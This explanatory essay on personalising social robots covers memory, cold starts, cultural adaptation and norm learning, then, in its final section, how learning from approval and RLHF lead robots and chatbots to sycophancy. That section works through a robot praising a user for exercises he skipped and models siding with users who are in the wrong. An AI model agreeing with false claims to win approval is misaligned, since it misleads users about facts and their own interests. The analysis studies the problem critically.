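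A film site shows a whole list and learns from what the user picks, whereas a robot usually carries out only its top-ranked action and gets a reaction to that one. Huang and colleagues suggest that the robot still keep the full ranking. If the user then says "can you do cleaning first?", the robot can count this as approval of cleaning, even though it had ranked another action higher.

Huang and colleagues also borrow a correction relevant to the feedback loop. The program divides the weight of each reaction by the probability that the robot would have chosen the action the user reacted to. If the robot prompts the user one morning in ten, each reaction to a prompt counts ten times. The correction fails if the robot has stopped prompting altogether, because there are no reactions to reweight. They give the formulas and possible uses but have not tried the design on users.

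### Written notes for a language model

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. To give a robot a memory, engineers store pieces of text and insert the relevant ones into the prompt, which is the text the model reads before it answers. Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026), in *Not Forgotten*, built such a memory for Kim, a humanoid robot head that talks and moves its face. In a system like theirs, the man's remark would go through these steps:

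1. **Storage.** The robot transcribes the remark and converts it into 1,536 numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A language model also rates his mood on two scales from −1 to 1. He was annoyed, so suppose it gives −0.6 for pleasantness and 0.8 for excitement.
2. **Retrieval.** On Sunday he asks, "What shall we do this morning?" The program converts the question in the same way and fetches the notes closest to it in meaning, three times as many as it needs.
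3. **Scoring.** It ranks these notes by a score and keeps the best.
4. **Action.** It adds them to the prompt, with an instruction to use memories naturally and not to bring up everything at once. The model might then write, "Let's leave the exercises until after lunch, when your knee is looser," and the robot speaks the sentence.

The score combines relevance with the strength of the memory:

score = 50 × similarity + strength

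strength = (3 × newness + 2 × ln(1 + times retrieved) + 1.5 × recent use) × (1 + 0.5 × emotion)

Newness falls from 1 to 0 over the ten days after a note is stored, and recent use falls from 1 to 0 over the twenty days after it was last retrieved. Emotion is the distance of the two mood ratings from zero, which here is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. By Sunday the note is six days old. Suppose the robot has retrieved it twice, most recently on Friday, and its similarity to the question is 0.6. Its strength is (1.2 + 2.2 + 1.35) × 1.5 = 7.1, and its score is 37.1. A neutral note from Saturday about marmalade, with a similarity of 0.45 and no retrievals, scores 26.6.

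In most cases, similarity determines which note the robot retrieves, but strength matters when two notes are about equally relevant. Because he snapped, the note is 1.5 times as strong as it would be if he had spoken calmly. The retrieval count never fades either, so a note the robot uses often can outrank a newer one that corrects it.

Kim is only a head, so it can use its memories only by talking. In *M2HRI*, Hasan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave memories to two small humanoid NAO robots. Their language model responds with a list of actions, such as speaking, gesturing or walking. Each robot stores facts, such as the man's weak right knee, separately from events, such as his refusal at breakfast on Monday. A third store holds the current conversation, and the robot empties it at the start of each session.

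### Pictures of his own cup

A robot arm can't tell which cup to pick up from a note that the user wants his own. Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a model may treat "my cup" as "a cup". Lee, Mo and Han (2026) describe a way around this without retraining the model in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*.

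The owner supplies about five photographs of their cup. One program finds every cup in view, and another compares each with the photographs. Each photograph counts as one vote for the cup it most resembles, and the system picks the cup with the most votes. It then tints that cup, say red, in the images the model receives, and changes the instruction from "my cup" to "the red cup". A tracker keeps the tint on the same cup as the arm moves.

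Lee and colleagues tested this on a real arm with eight kinds of household object, placing the owner's object beside two lookalikes in each trial. The unaided model selected the right object in 30 per cent of trials, about the rate expected from guessing, and the tint raised this to 80 per cent. When the arm also had to pick up and place the object, success rose from 18.8 to 58.8 per cent. Written descriptions of the object helped much less. In about half of the remaining failures, the system had marked different objects in different camera views. In the others, the arm fumbled the right object.

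A robot may need to store very little to adapt to how a person likes things done, as well as to their belongings. For TacStyle, the person's usual setting for folding shirts would be a single number.

The designs also differ in how easily a robot can forget. Andriella and colleagues treat forgetting as useful because old records expose private information and can be out of date if the person has changed. The man can have the robot delete a note or a set of photographs. But a numerical profile spreads the effect of one remark over many numbers, so traces can remain after the robot deletes the remark. Huang and colleagues point to "unlearning" methods, which retrain the model to fit the unwanted data badly while still fitting the rest.

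### The first weeks with a new owner

At the cold start, when a robot first meets a user, it has no notes or photographs of them and no record of their reactions. Huang and colleagues distinguish between knowing what suits nearly everyone, what suits a group such as people recovering from surgery, and what suits the individual user. Early on, the robot has to rely on the first two.

A simple way for a robot to adapt from group data to an individual is to treat the group's record as imaginary experience with the new user. Suppose that 60 per cent of knee patients accept a morning prompt, and that the designer counts this as ten mornings with a new patient, six accepted and four refused. After he refuses five real prompts, the robot's estimate is 6 out of 15, or 40 per cent. After twenty real prompts, of which he has accepted two, it is 8 out of 30, or 27 per cent. The more mornings the designer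 counts the group's record as, the longer the robot treats him as a typical patient. With a hundred instead of ten, the estimate after the same twenty prompts would still be 52 per cent.

Andriella and colleagues warn that a cold start can push a robot towards stereotypes, for instance if it bases its first assumptions on a person's age or culture. Grouping people by a relevant measurement is safer. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes a proposal by Ramachandran and Scassellati to test children's knowledge first, group them by the result, and learn one question order for each group.

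Robots can also start from a general model when they read emotions. *Toward Personalized Affect-Aware Socially Assistive Robot Tutors in Long-Term Interventions for Children* (2021) reports that models adapted to individual autistic children recognised their emotional states better than a model without personalisation. This better recognition doesn't show that the children learned more.

*Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children with Autism* (Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed account of a cold start in real homes. The researchers placed a small robot called Kiwi with 17 autistic children aged three to seven, for an average of 41 days. Kiwi presented maths games on a tablet and learned which of five difficulty levels suited each child. Its reward was the level of the game, or minus the level if the child made more than five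 mistakes. A level-four game therefore earned 4 points if the child made three mistakes, and −4 points if the child made six.

The difficulty began to settle only after more than a hundred games, or about ten sessions. Children completed 14 sessions on average, so Kiwi was still adjusting the difficulty for most of its stay. Its initial predictions came from one session with each of 31 children who were not autistic. Among the seven children with usable video, those who needed easier games were less engaged. Clabaugh and colleagues suspect this was because these children had to play many games that were too hard before Kiwi adapted to them.

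### Gains in learning

Personalised teaching has the best evidence of a benefit beyond enjoyment. Leyzberg, Spaulding and Scassellati (2014), in *Personalizing robot tutors to individuals' learning differences*, had 80 people solve logic puzzles on a grid with a robot's help. The robot adjusted its help to the person's strengths and weaknesses in two of the four conditions. People who got personalised help did better on the tests afterwards.

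The size of this effect is unclear because the researchers describe it as a "one-sigma" improvement, meaning one standard deviation, but also equate it with the 68th percentile. If scores follow a normal distribution, one standard deviation above average is the 84th percentile, while the 68th is only about half a standard deviation above average. Either would be a worthwhile gain from fairly simple adjustments.

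Leyzberg and other colleagues later tested a robot that taught English to native Spanish speakers and ordered the lessons by its estimate of each student's skills. Yang, Vindolet and colleagues' (2023) review of such experiments, *On the impact of robot personalization on human-robot interaction*, reports that students with personalised lessons learned more than those without, but gives no figure. A separate comparison by Leyzberg's group, cited by Andriella and colleagues, found that students learned more from a personalised tutor when it was physically present than when it was a voice or a figure on a screen.

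*An Introduction to Causal Inference Methods for Observational Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2023) describes a robot tutor that offered hints to children who avoided help and withheld them from children who asked for too much. These children used help more sensibly and scored better on tests than children who could have hints whenever they liked. A robot rewarded only with praise would probably have learned to give hints freely.

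The evidence from Kiwi is harder to interpret. The 16 children who finished gained about seven points on each of two standard maths tests, where the average score is a little over 100. Dividing this average gain by the spread of the scores gives a Cohen's d of about 0.54, and researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect.

But the study had no control group, because autistic children differ so much that the researchers compared each child only with themselves. All the children were also in full-time education and therapy, and they had taken the same kind of test a few weeks earlier. The robot never found a suitable level for one child, yet that child gained 15 points on one test and 12 on the other, among the five largest gains on each. The children may have benefited from a month of maths games, whether or not the robot chose the difficulty well.

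Longer contact with a socially skilled robot doesn't guarantee learning. *Empathic Robot for Group Learning* (2019) reports no significant learning gains after four sessions over two months in a school. That robot taught groups, so the result is better evidence about the effect of an empathic manner than about personalisation.

There is even less evidence of health benefits. In Yang and colleagues' review, the experiment closest to the man's physiotherapy is by Schneider and Kummert, who compared a robot that chose the user's exercises with one that let the user choose. People found the first robot warmer and more competent, trusted it more, and more often volunteered to repeat the session. Repeating sessions could improve health, but the review does not report that anyone's fitness changed.

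### Gains in liking and engagement

People think better of a robot that remembers them. Aschenbrenner and colleagues asked 43 people, mostly students, for six preferences, such as their favourite comfort food, and typed the answers into the memory of a robot called Kim. A week later, each person watched two videos. In one, Kim gave everyone the same replies, such as suggesting pizza. In the other, Kim used the person's answers, and might suggest ramen to someone who had named it as their comfort food.

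Participants rated the robot with a memory as more sociable than one that remembered nothing (4.40 against 3.77 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.60). The largest difference was in ratings of "trustworthy" (4.09 against 3.21), although remembering a favourite dish is no evidence that a robot's advice is sound. When participants had to choose, 27 preferred the robot with the memory and 16 preferred the one without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.093). A much simpler program that inserted the name of the dish into a fixed sentence might have done as well, since the only comparison was with a robot that had no memory.

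Hasan and colleagues also used videos. Of their 105 participants, only 15 judged memory, while the others judged the robots' personalities or turn-taking. The 15 rated robots with long-term memory far higher for recall (d = 1.68) and for awareness of the user's preferences (d = 3.27), and somewhat higher for naturalness (d = 0.80). The study's design almost guaranteed the first two results, because the scene was about recalling the user's preferences and one pair of robots had no long-term memory.

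Meeting a robot repeatedly may feel different from watching a video of one remembering someone. Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks (2022) arranged five sessions over two months between a robot and 46 children aged eight to ten. The robot held the children's interest longer when its memory carried over from earlier sessions and followed each child's interests. Yang and colleagues add that the children felt closer to it, but that personalisation made no substantial difference to the need for familiarity and similarity. Interest that lasts two months is useful to a teacher or therapist if the robot uses it for something worthwhile.

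People may also respond to the impression of personalisation. Yang and colleagues cite experiments by Cong Li in which people reacted well to messages they believed were personal, including some that weren't. An experimenter could separate this effect from that of real personalisation by comparing a robot that uses the owner's real history with one that only sounds as if it does.

### What researchers tend to measure

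Andriella and colleagues use the term "positivity bias" for their field's suspected tendency to study benefits more than risks. Yang and colleagues had reached a similar view three years earlier, observing that studies usually test whether personalisation improves some chosen feature, so they find either an improvement or no difference. For example, a study that measures only engagement can't show that users have become more dependent.

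The summary table in Yang and colleagues' review omits some harms that they describe elsewhere. Its effects column lists a benefit for nine of the ten studies and nothing for the tenth. The entry for an experiment by Churamani and colleagues, one of the nine, is "Improved impressions of the robot for the users". Elsewhere in the review, Yang and colleagues report that the personalised robot in that experiment scored worse for safety, and that participants advised against using it in the real world because it couldn't reliably understand speech in noisy surroundings.

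Studies of newer robots that use language models have not yet settled what remembering a person improves. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 86 studies of such robots and found the research largely exploratory, with set-ups and measures so varied that the results are hard to combine.

Aschenbrenner and colleagues tested whether remembering personal details makes a robot seem creepy, scary, uncanny or weird. The average rating was 4.22 without the memory and 4.23 with it. But the participants had supplied the details themselves, and these concerned things like food, hobbies and holidays, not sensitive subjects such as an illness or a family quarrel.

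## How individual feedback can make a robot culturally sensitive

The designer of a home robot has to decide how close it should come to someone before talking, and how it should greet and address them. What people find polite differs between cultures. A designer who never thinks about culture will probably choose what feels normal in their own, and buyers from other cultures then have to live with those norms. Bruno, Mastrogiovanni and colleagues (2017), in *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic*, add that designers often make these choices implicitly, which makes it hard to adapt the robot to another culture later.

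Feedback from the individual user can correct this. If he steps back whenever the robot comes within a metre, it can learn to stop sooner without being told where he comes from. But it has to stand too close to him a few times to learn this, and some mistakes, such as an unwelcome hug, are serious even if they happen only once. As at any cold start, the robot can begin with assumptions about the user's group and correct them based on his reactions.

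### Measured differences between cultures

In *Investigating the influence of culture on proxemic behaviors for humanoid robots*, Eresha, Häring and colleagues (2013) measured how far 12 Arab and 12 German participants stood from two Nao robots, humanoids 56 cm tall. The robots were switched on but didn't move or speak. Each participant put the second robot where it seemed right, then stood at a comfortable distance for an imaginary conversation with both. The Arab participants stood about 66 cm from the robots on average, and the Germans about 86 cm. The participants set these distances by moving themselves, although later papers sometimes describe them as placing a robot that far away.

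Distances varied a lot within each group, with standard deviations of 20 cm for the Arab participants and 26 cm for the Germans. If the distances are normally distributed, a randomly picked Arab participant would stand farther away than a randomly picked German about 27 per cent of the time.

In a second experiment with mostly the same people, the robots walked up to each participant twice, stopping once at 65 cm and once at 85 cm. Half of each group preferred the shorter distance and half the longer one. Many participants hadn't noticed the difference, and the robots' gibberish speech and wandering gaze had unsettled some of them. Two Germans thought the robots were planning to attack. Among those who noticed the difference and weren't distracted, five of six Arabs and four of seven Germans preferred the distance typical of their own group, but these numbers are too small to show much. In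 both groups, people who preferred the shorter distance had been less anxious about robots beforehand.

Other studies have found differences in how people want a robot to talk. Eresha and colleagues cite an experiment in which Chinese participants found a robot more likeable and trustworthy when it made recommendations indirectly, while German participants were less likely to accept them. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (Bruno, Chong and colleagues, 2017) summarises experiments in which American and Chinese participants trusted a robot more when it followed the norms of their own culture.

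Differences in general attitudes to robots are harder to use. *Designing for culturally responsive social robots* describes a study in which Chinese and Korean participants were more engaged with a robot than Germans, who preferred to use robots as tools. It also cites a survey in which Japanese people worried more than others about the effect of robots on society. Yet according to *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*, some studies find that Japanese participants grant robots more autonomy than Americans do. That review concludes it is still unclear how, and in which contexts, culture shapes the acceptance of robots.

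When older or ill people receive care, norms also govern who takes part in decisions. *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* cites work in India where robots for dementia care needed to be more sensitive to decisions made by the whole family. It also cites work in Pakistan, where acceptance depended on the robot speaking Urdu and respecting religion.

A robot that knew a culture's manners perfectly might still be wrong to copy them, because people may expect different behaviour from a machine. In *Should robots be polite?*, Lumer and Buschmeier (2023) interviewed 17 German speakers and showed them a talking robot head partway through. Most expected it to follow simple rules of politeness, but not to use the tact that people use to look after each other's feelings. People may also keep a different distance from a robot than from another person.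 Eresha and colleagues cite a distance of 23 to 25 cm for a conversation between two Arabs, far less than their Arab participants kept from the robots.

### How CARESSES combines group assumptions with conversation

CARESSES was a European and Japanese project that began in 2017 and adapted a robot to the cultures of older people. It used Pepper, a humanoid about four feet tall made by SoftBank Robotics. Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017), in *The CARESSES EU-Japan project*, set out the plan, which was to start from the person's cultural group and then refine the picture using preferences that the person expresses. Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots*, explain how it works:

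1. Experts list things that could matter to a user from any culture, such as foods, holidays, greetings and distances. The list is the same for everyone, because an elderly Englishwoman might sleep on a tatami mat, however unlikely that is.
2. For each culture, they estimate how likely each item is to apply to one of its members. They use five levels, from "very low" (0.05) to "very high" (0.7).
3. The robot loads the estimates for the user's culture and begins with the likeliest options. With a British user, for example, it waves instead of bowing.
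4. It checks its guesses by asking questions such as "Is it ok if I stand this close to you?", starting with the likeliest items. If someone says they don't eat breakfast, it can skip all the questions about breakfast foods.
5. It stores the answers in a separate layer for that person, and these replace the group estimates.
6. It uses each answer to revise its guess about the person's culture, and with it the predictions about everything it hasn't yet asked.

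The last step uses the same arithmetic as learning from choices. Suppose a man says he is Italian, and the robot gives Italian habits a probability of 80 per cent, German habits 10 and Japanese habits 10. He then says that he eats ham and cheese for breakfast. If the chance of this is 0.05 for an Italian, 0.7 for a German and 0.1 for a Japanese person, multiplying each probability by the matching chance gives 0.04, 0.07 and 0.01. Rescaling these puts German habits at 58 per cent and Italian ones at 33, so the robot is now more likely to ask him about German public holidays.

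Bruno and colleagues tested the method on the answers of 159 Italian and German volunteers to questions about 122 habits, attitudes and social norms. No robot took part; the researchers replayed the answers to see how quickly the program would find the items that applied to each person. The version that revised its guesses and skipped questions found half of these items with less than half as many questions as a program that asked in random order. But people aren't consistent (someone who says no to breakfast may still have coffee and a biscuit at eight), so skipping questions made the program miss at least one item for about two thirds of the Italians and three quarters of the Germans.

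### The trial with older people

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested the robot in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Of the 45 residents who agreed to take part, 33 completed the trial. Their average age was 82. Fifteen identified mainly as English, 15 as Indian and three as Japanese.

The researchers randomly assigned residents to one of three groups. Of those who finished, twelve had the full CARESSES robot, which knew their cultural background, eleven had a more limited version that didn't, and ten had no robot and received their usual care. With an English resident, the full version would wave and bring up football, while the limited version might bow and ask whether he liked sumo wrestling. Residents with a robot could use it for up to 18 hours over six sessions in two weeks. They could talk to it, play games, watch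 videos or call relatives, and they didn't know which version they had.

In the second week, both versions of the robot also learned from the resident's replies. If he said he didn't like football, both would remember this and try other sports. But only the full version would guess that he might enjoy other things from Japan if he said he liked sumo.

| Average score, before → after | Full robot | Limited robot | No robot |
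|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional well-being (0–100, higher is better) | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
| Loneliness (8–32, lower is better) | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |
| Physical health (0–100, higher is better) | 57.2 → 53.9 | 59.1 → 55.1 | 61.7 → 62.6 |
| Robot's cultural competence, as rated by residents after one and two weeks (0–28) | 20.8 → 22.4 | 19.5 → 21.3 | – |

Emotional well-being was significantly better with the full robot than with no robot (p = 0.019), and also when the researchers combined the two robot groups (p = 0.031). Loneliness and physical health didn't change significantly. The rise in well-being within the group that used the culturally competent robot was not statistically significant, although Middlesex University's *Culturally competent robots could improve mental health and loneliness in older people* (2020) announced a "significant improvement"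 in these residents' mental health. Much of the difference between the robot and no-robot groups came from the residents without a robot, whose score fell by 15 points. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of these residents may have been disappointed to see others get one.

They also compared twelve outcomes each time without correcting for the number of tests, so one significant result could easily be due to chance. The trial is reasonable evidence that two weeks with a talkative robot does older people no obvious harm and may help their mood. It is much weaker evidence that the robot's cultural knowledge helps, because Papadopoulos and colleagues report no significant difference between the two robots.

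The study can't isolate the effect of individual feedback because both robots used it. During the week when both were learning from replies, residents' ratings of cultural competence rose by 1.6 points for the full robot and 1.8 for the limited one. This would be expected if individual feedback made a robot seem more sensitive even without cultural knowledge. But the residents were also getting used to the robot, which could also have raised their ratings.

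### A worked example: how far away to stand

Suppose the man with the bad knee lives in Germany, and his robot starts from a group average of 85 cm. When it stops there to talk, he beckons it closer until it is 65 cm away. The robot can count the group average as *w* imaginary observations, as it did with the record of other knee patients:

estimate = (w × 85 + sum of the observed distances) / (w + number of observations)

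If *w* is 1, the assumption and a single observation carry equal weight. After one observation, the estimate is (85 + 65) / 2, or 75 cm. The table shows what happens if he keeps calling the robot to 65 cm, for three values of *w*:

| Observations of 65 cm | w = ¼ | w = 1 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 cm | 85 cm | 85 cm |
| 1 | 69 cm | 75 cm | 83 cm |
| 3 | 67 cm | 70 cm | 80 cm |
| 9 | 66 cm | 67 cm | 76 cm |

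The best value of *w* is the variance of one person's reactions from day to day, divided by the variance between members of the group. A robot should therefore rely less on a group's average when the members of the group differ more from each other. The Germans in Eresha and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of 26 cm. If the man's own reactions vary that much from day to day, *w* should be 1. If they vary by only 13 cm, *w* should be ¼, and a single reaction should take the robot most of the way to 65 cm.

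The robot doesn't need the reason he wants it closer, because 65 cm is right whether he grew up in Cairo or is hard of hearing. The reason matters if the robot also uses the distance to infer his culture, as CARESSES does with answers about breakfast. It might then change how it greets him, even if he only wanted it closer so he could hear the news.

If a user says nothing when the robot stops 85 cm away, the robot may never learn that they would like it closer unless it occasionally tries a shorter distance.

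### Learning norms from disapproval

People seldom explain a norm unless someone breaks it, and even then they may only frown. Bruno and colleagues' 2019 paper includes a scene that experts in transcultural nursing (the study of how culture affects care) wrote to guide developers. In the scene, the robot Pepper asks an Indian woman, Mrs Chakrabarti, for her full name and then calls her Purnima. She goes quiet and looks annoyed. Pepper then calls her "Auntie", puts its hands together, bows slightly and apologises for using her first name.

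To do this, a robot has to detect the annoyance and work out what caused it. She might dislike being called by her first name, the way Pepper pronounced it, or being asked questions by a robot at all. Pepper can pick the first explanation because its knowledge base contains the rule that using an older person's first name is offensive in India. It could have used that rule to avoid the mistake. A robot without the rule would have to change one thing at a time and watch her face over several conversations.

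A robot can also miss disapproval when the user is too polite to show it. In another CARESSES script, the robot offers to set up a video call for Mrs Yamada, a 75-year-old Japanese woman. She replies "Maybe later" and says she doesn't know how to do it. The script attributes this to fear of unfamiliar technology, noting that Japan is one of the countries most averse to uncertainty, and the robot encourages her to try. But "maybe later" can also be a polite refusal, and a robot that always takes it as nervousness will keep pressing people who have already said no.

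A frown shows the robot what to stop doing, but not what to do instead. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes prohibitions, which rule actions out, from prescriptions, which say what to do. The researchers showed 80 people pictures of eight places, such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and asked what one is supposed to do or not allowed to do there. Seventy of the 80 most common prescriptions applied to only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 most common prohibitions. In a second experiment, people recognised a place's prescriptions faster than its prohibitions and agreed on them more. Malle and colleagues conclude that a robot must know the prescriptions wherever it works. It will learn these more easily if people tell it what to do than if they frown at it.

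### Learning norms from a community

One objection to learning culture from an individual is that a culture is shared. If a user likes the robot to stand 65 cm away, that may just be his taste. Malle and colleagues' definition of a norm supports this objection, because it says an instruction is a norm in a community only if enough members follow it and also demand that others follow it. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they don't demand it of each other, so this is only a widespread preference. Queuing for the coffee is a norm because people do demand it of each other. A robot that learns from reward alone can't distinguish the two, because complaints about milk and about jumping the queue both lower its reward.

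They propose to record each norm together with the community, the situation, the action, how strongly people demand it, and how many people comply. The strength runs from −1 for the strictest prohibition to +1 for the strictest requirement. A robot would acquire its norms in four stages:

1. Researchers ask members of the community what people should and shouldn't do in each situation. For a robot that assists nurses, they would also consult training materials and hospital manuals.
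2. They put the resulting norms into a program that has no body yet, and it uses them to plan its actions.
3. People play a game with the program. It proposes what to do in a given situation, and they tell it whether that would be acceptable.
4. The researchers repeat the process in more realistic settings, including virtual reality, and let a physical robot loose only when it follows the norms reliably.

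Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, tested a simpler approach on a physical robot. They drove a Pepper robot through ten places on a university campus, including kitchens, bathrooms and a library. In each place, it asked up to three yes-or-no questions about which of its actions were allowed. It stored every answer with a measure of uncertainty, which grew if a later answer contradicted an earlier one. The robot learned that it could talk loudly in a kitchen but not in an office, and it ended up unsure about talking quietly in a library.

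A single experimenter typed in all the answers, so Pepper relied on one person's account of the campus's norms. But someone who knows a place well can report its norms, including ones they dislike. A smoker, for example, can tell a robot that people don't smoke in the library. The wording of the robot's question therefore matters, because "Do you mind if I talk here?" is about the user's own preference rather than the norm, which the robot could learn by asking "Do people here mind talking?"

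The robot can also watch what a person demands of others. If the man hushes the robot during the evening news, he may just want to hear the programme. But if he also hushes his daughter and the neighbour, he probably thinks people in his home should be quiet then. This is evidence about only one household, so the robot would need reactions from many members of a community to learn what that community expects.

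An owner's preferences are enough to guide much of what a robot does alone with him. Nobody else has a reason to care whether it stands 65 or 85 cm from his armchair. His approval is a less reliable guide when the robot deals with other people. If it greets a neighbour the way he likes to be greeted, it may offend her, and his feedback won't reveal this.

### Whether group assumptions are stereotypes

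According to the abstract of *Can Current Methods in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Make Robots Culturally Robust?*, cultural stereotypes overwhelm research on social robots, and current methods may be unable to represent culture adequately.

This criticism readily applies to the fuzzy-logic framework. It uses individualism scores for 110 countries, which measure whether people mainly look after themselves and their immediate family or rely on a wider group. A program sorts the countries into two overlapping clusters, and a rule gives people from more individualistic countries a larger talking distance, between 45 and 120 cm. Guatemala scores 6 out of 100, so the robot would come close to any Guatemalan, even a very shy one. Eresha and colleagues' figures suggest that the rule would often be wrong even if the averages were right.

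Bruno and colleagues reply that stereotyping means treating what is true of most people as true of everyone, whereas CARESSES works with probabilities. Even its highest level, 0.7, leaves a 30 per cent chance that the item doesn't apply. *Diversity-aware social robots meet people* (2022) makes a similar argument for all the ways people differ, not only culture. It proposes that a robot start from what it knows about a group so that it can learn about the individual faster.

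This reply works only for assumptions that the robot goes on to test. CARESSES asks about the most likely items first, and an older person may tire of questions long before the robot reaches the unlikely ones. It may never ask the Englishwoman who sleeps on a tatami mat about her bed. The first guess can also cause offence before anyone corrects it, especially if the robot bases it on appearance. In the script, Pepper infers from Mrs Chakrabarti's sari that she is Indian. In the trial, the residents said what culture they identified with, which is safer and takes only a moment.

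A robot could use group assumptions more sparingly, though dropping them entirely wouldn't make it neutral, since it would still need some greeting for the first day. In the test with Italian and German volunteers, cultural knowledge saved many questions about holidays and far fewer about sport. The program also beat random questioning when it started with no nationality, and even when it started by assuming that an Italian was Japanese. So a designer could have the robot use nationality to guess which holidays someone celebrates, but treat everyone alike when it asks about sport.

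### Mixed backgrounds and people who reject their culture's norms

Many of the Germans in that test had lived in Italy for a long time. For those who still lived there, the program generally learned faster when it started from Italian assumptions. For example, they tended not to eat ham and cheese for breakfast.

The program has no good way to represent a user who mixes cultures. Its probabilities for Italian, German and Japanese culture add up to 100 per cent, so a 50–50 split between Italian and German means that she is equally likely to be one or the other. She may be both, with an Italian breakfast and German holidays. Her direct answers are stored in her personal layer and aren't affected, but the program's guesses about everything else will be poor. It could keep a separate estimate for each area of life, such as food, holidays and forms of address, but it would then have to ask her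 more questions.

Another CARESSES script concerns Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot who moved to the UK when she was 20. The robot hugs her and then asks, "Would you prefer me to call you Kyria Maria?" *Kyria* is Greek for "Mrs", and she is pleased. The question is a good way to use a cultural guess, because she could just as easily have said no. But the robot had already hugged her, and a woman who had left Cyprus partly to get away from its customs would have had no chance to refuse that. A robot could avoid this by being more cautious when a mistake would be harder to undo. It might bring up a topic of conversation without asking, ask before it uses a title, and wait for an invitation before it touches anyone.

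People who reject one of their culture's norms usually keep others. Suppose an Indian man tells the robot to use his first name instead of a respectful title. The robot should do so, whatever his reasons. But if it also takes his request as evidence that he isn't very Indian, it may stop suggesting the Hindi films he loves.

His family may also describe him as they would like him to be. Bruno and colleagues let relatives and caregivers enter information about the user during setup. A daughter who wishes her father still prayed might enter that he does, and the robot would then offer to walk him to the prayer table every morning. The system stores what a relative enters as a known fact, so nothing prompts it to ask him whether it is true.

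## How seeking approval leads a robot to agree too much

At breakfast, the man with the bad knee sometimes tells his robot that he did his exercises the day before and has already taken his tablet, when the robot's records show that he did neither. He may be annoyed if the robot points this out, but he will probably smile if it says "Well done". That praise would be sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant.

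### A worked example

Suppose the man makes 100 statements that the robot can check, and 60 of them are right. He approves 80 per cent of the time when the robot agrees with him, whether or not he is right, and 50 per cent of the time when it corrects him.

| | Robot always agrees | Robot always tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals when he is right (60 statements) | 48 | 48 |
| Approvals when he is wrong (40 statements) | 32 | 20 |
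| Average approval per statement | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Replies that are true | 60% | 100% |

A robot that learns only from approval will therefore learn to agree with its user, even though 40 of its 100 replies are then false. This can happen without the robot intending to flatter the user.

The man in this example welcomes half of all corrections, so he isn't especially vain. The honest robot still gets less approval than the one that always agrees, because it corrects him each time he is wrong and a correction gets 0.30 less approval than agreement. The more often he is wrong, the more the robot gains by agreeing. If only 30 of his 100 statements were right, the gap in average approval per statement would grow from 0.12 to 0.21.

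The robot could learn to correct his mistakes if he found out about its false replies. Suppose he discovers half of them later and takes a point away each time. Agreeing with a mistake then earns 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 on average, less than the 0.50 for correcting it. But to learn this, the robot would have to connect his complaint to something it said hours or days earlier, which a program like Nexi's can't do.

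### How training strengthens the habit

Many newer robots get their sentences from a language model, which its makers have usually trained on approval before the robot meets its owner. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model agree more with false beliefs. In their idealised version, training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

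new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly the training favours high rewards. Take a statement that the man has got wrong, with a reward of 0.80 for agreeing and 0.50 for correcting him. If the model did each half the time before training, it ends up like this:

| β | How often the model agrees with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% |
| 1 | 57% |
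| 5 | 82% |
| 10 | 95% |

A fairly small difference in reward can thus make agreement an almost fixed habit. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A model that initially agreed with only 1 per cent of such mistakes would reach about 4 per cent at β = 5. If people rewarded corrections more than agreement, training would make the model more honest, according to the same formula.

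Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with the user. They took factual questions, added pressure from a user who was wrong, and generated 64 replies to each question that agreed with him and 64 that corrected him. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As they sampled more answers, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others.

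So training on approval doesn't always lead to more agreement, and on most of these questions it led to less. But a home robot may be more prone to agree too much than a chatbot. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who asks a question also rates the answer, because he still has the same misconception when he rates it, while a stranger might know better. They didn't test this, but the man does both ask his robot questions and rate its answers.

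### Agreement in chatbots

Most of the measurements come from chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 language models 11,587 prompts about personal and social matters. On average, the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The researchers chose only posts where forum users had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases.

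The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see how such replies affect readers. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25 per cent more "in the right" and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel. Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more and were keener to use them again.

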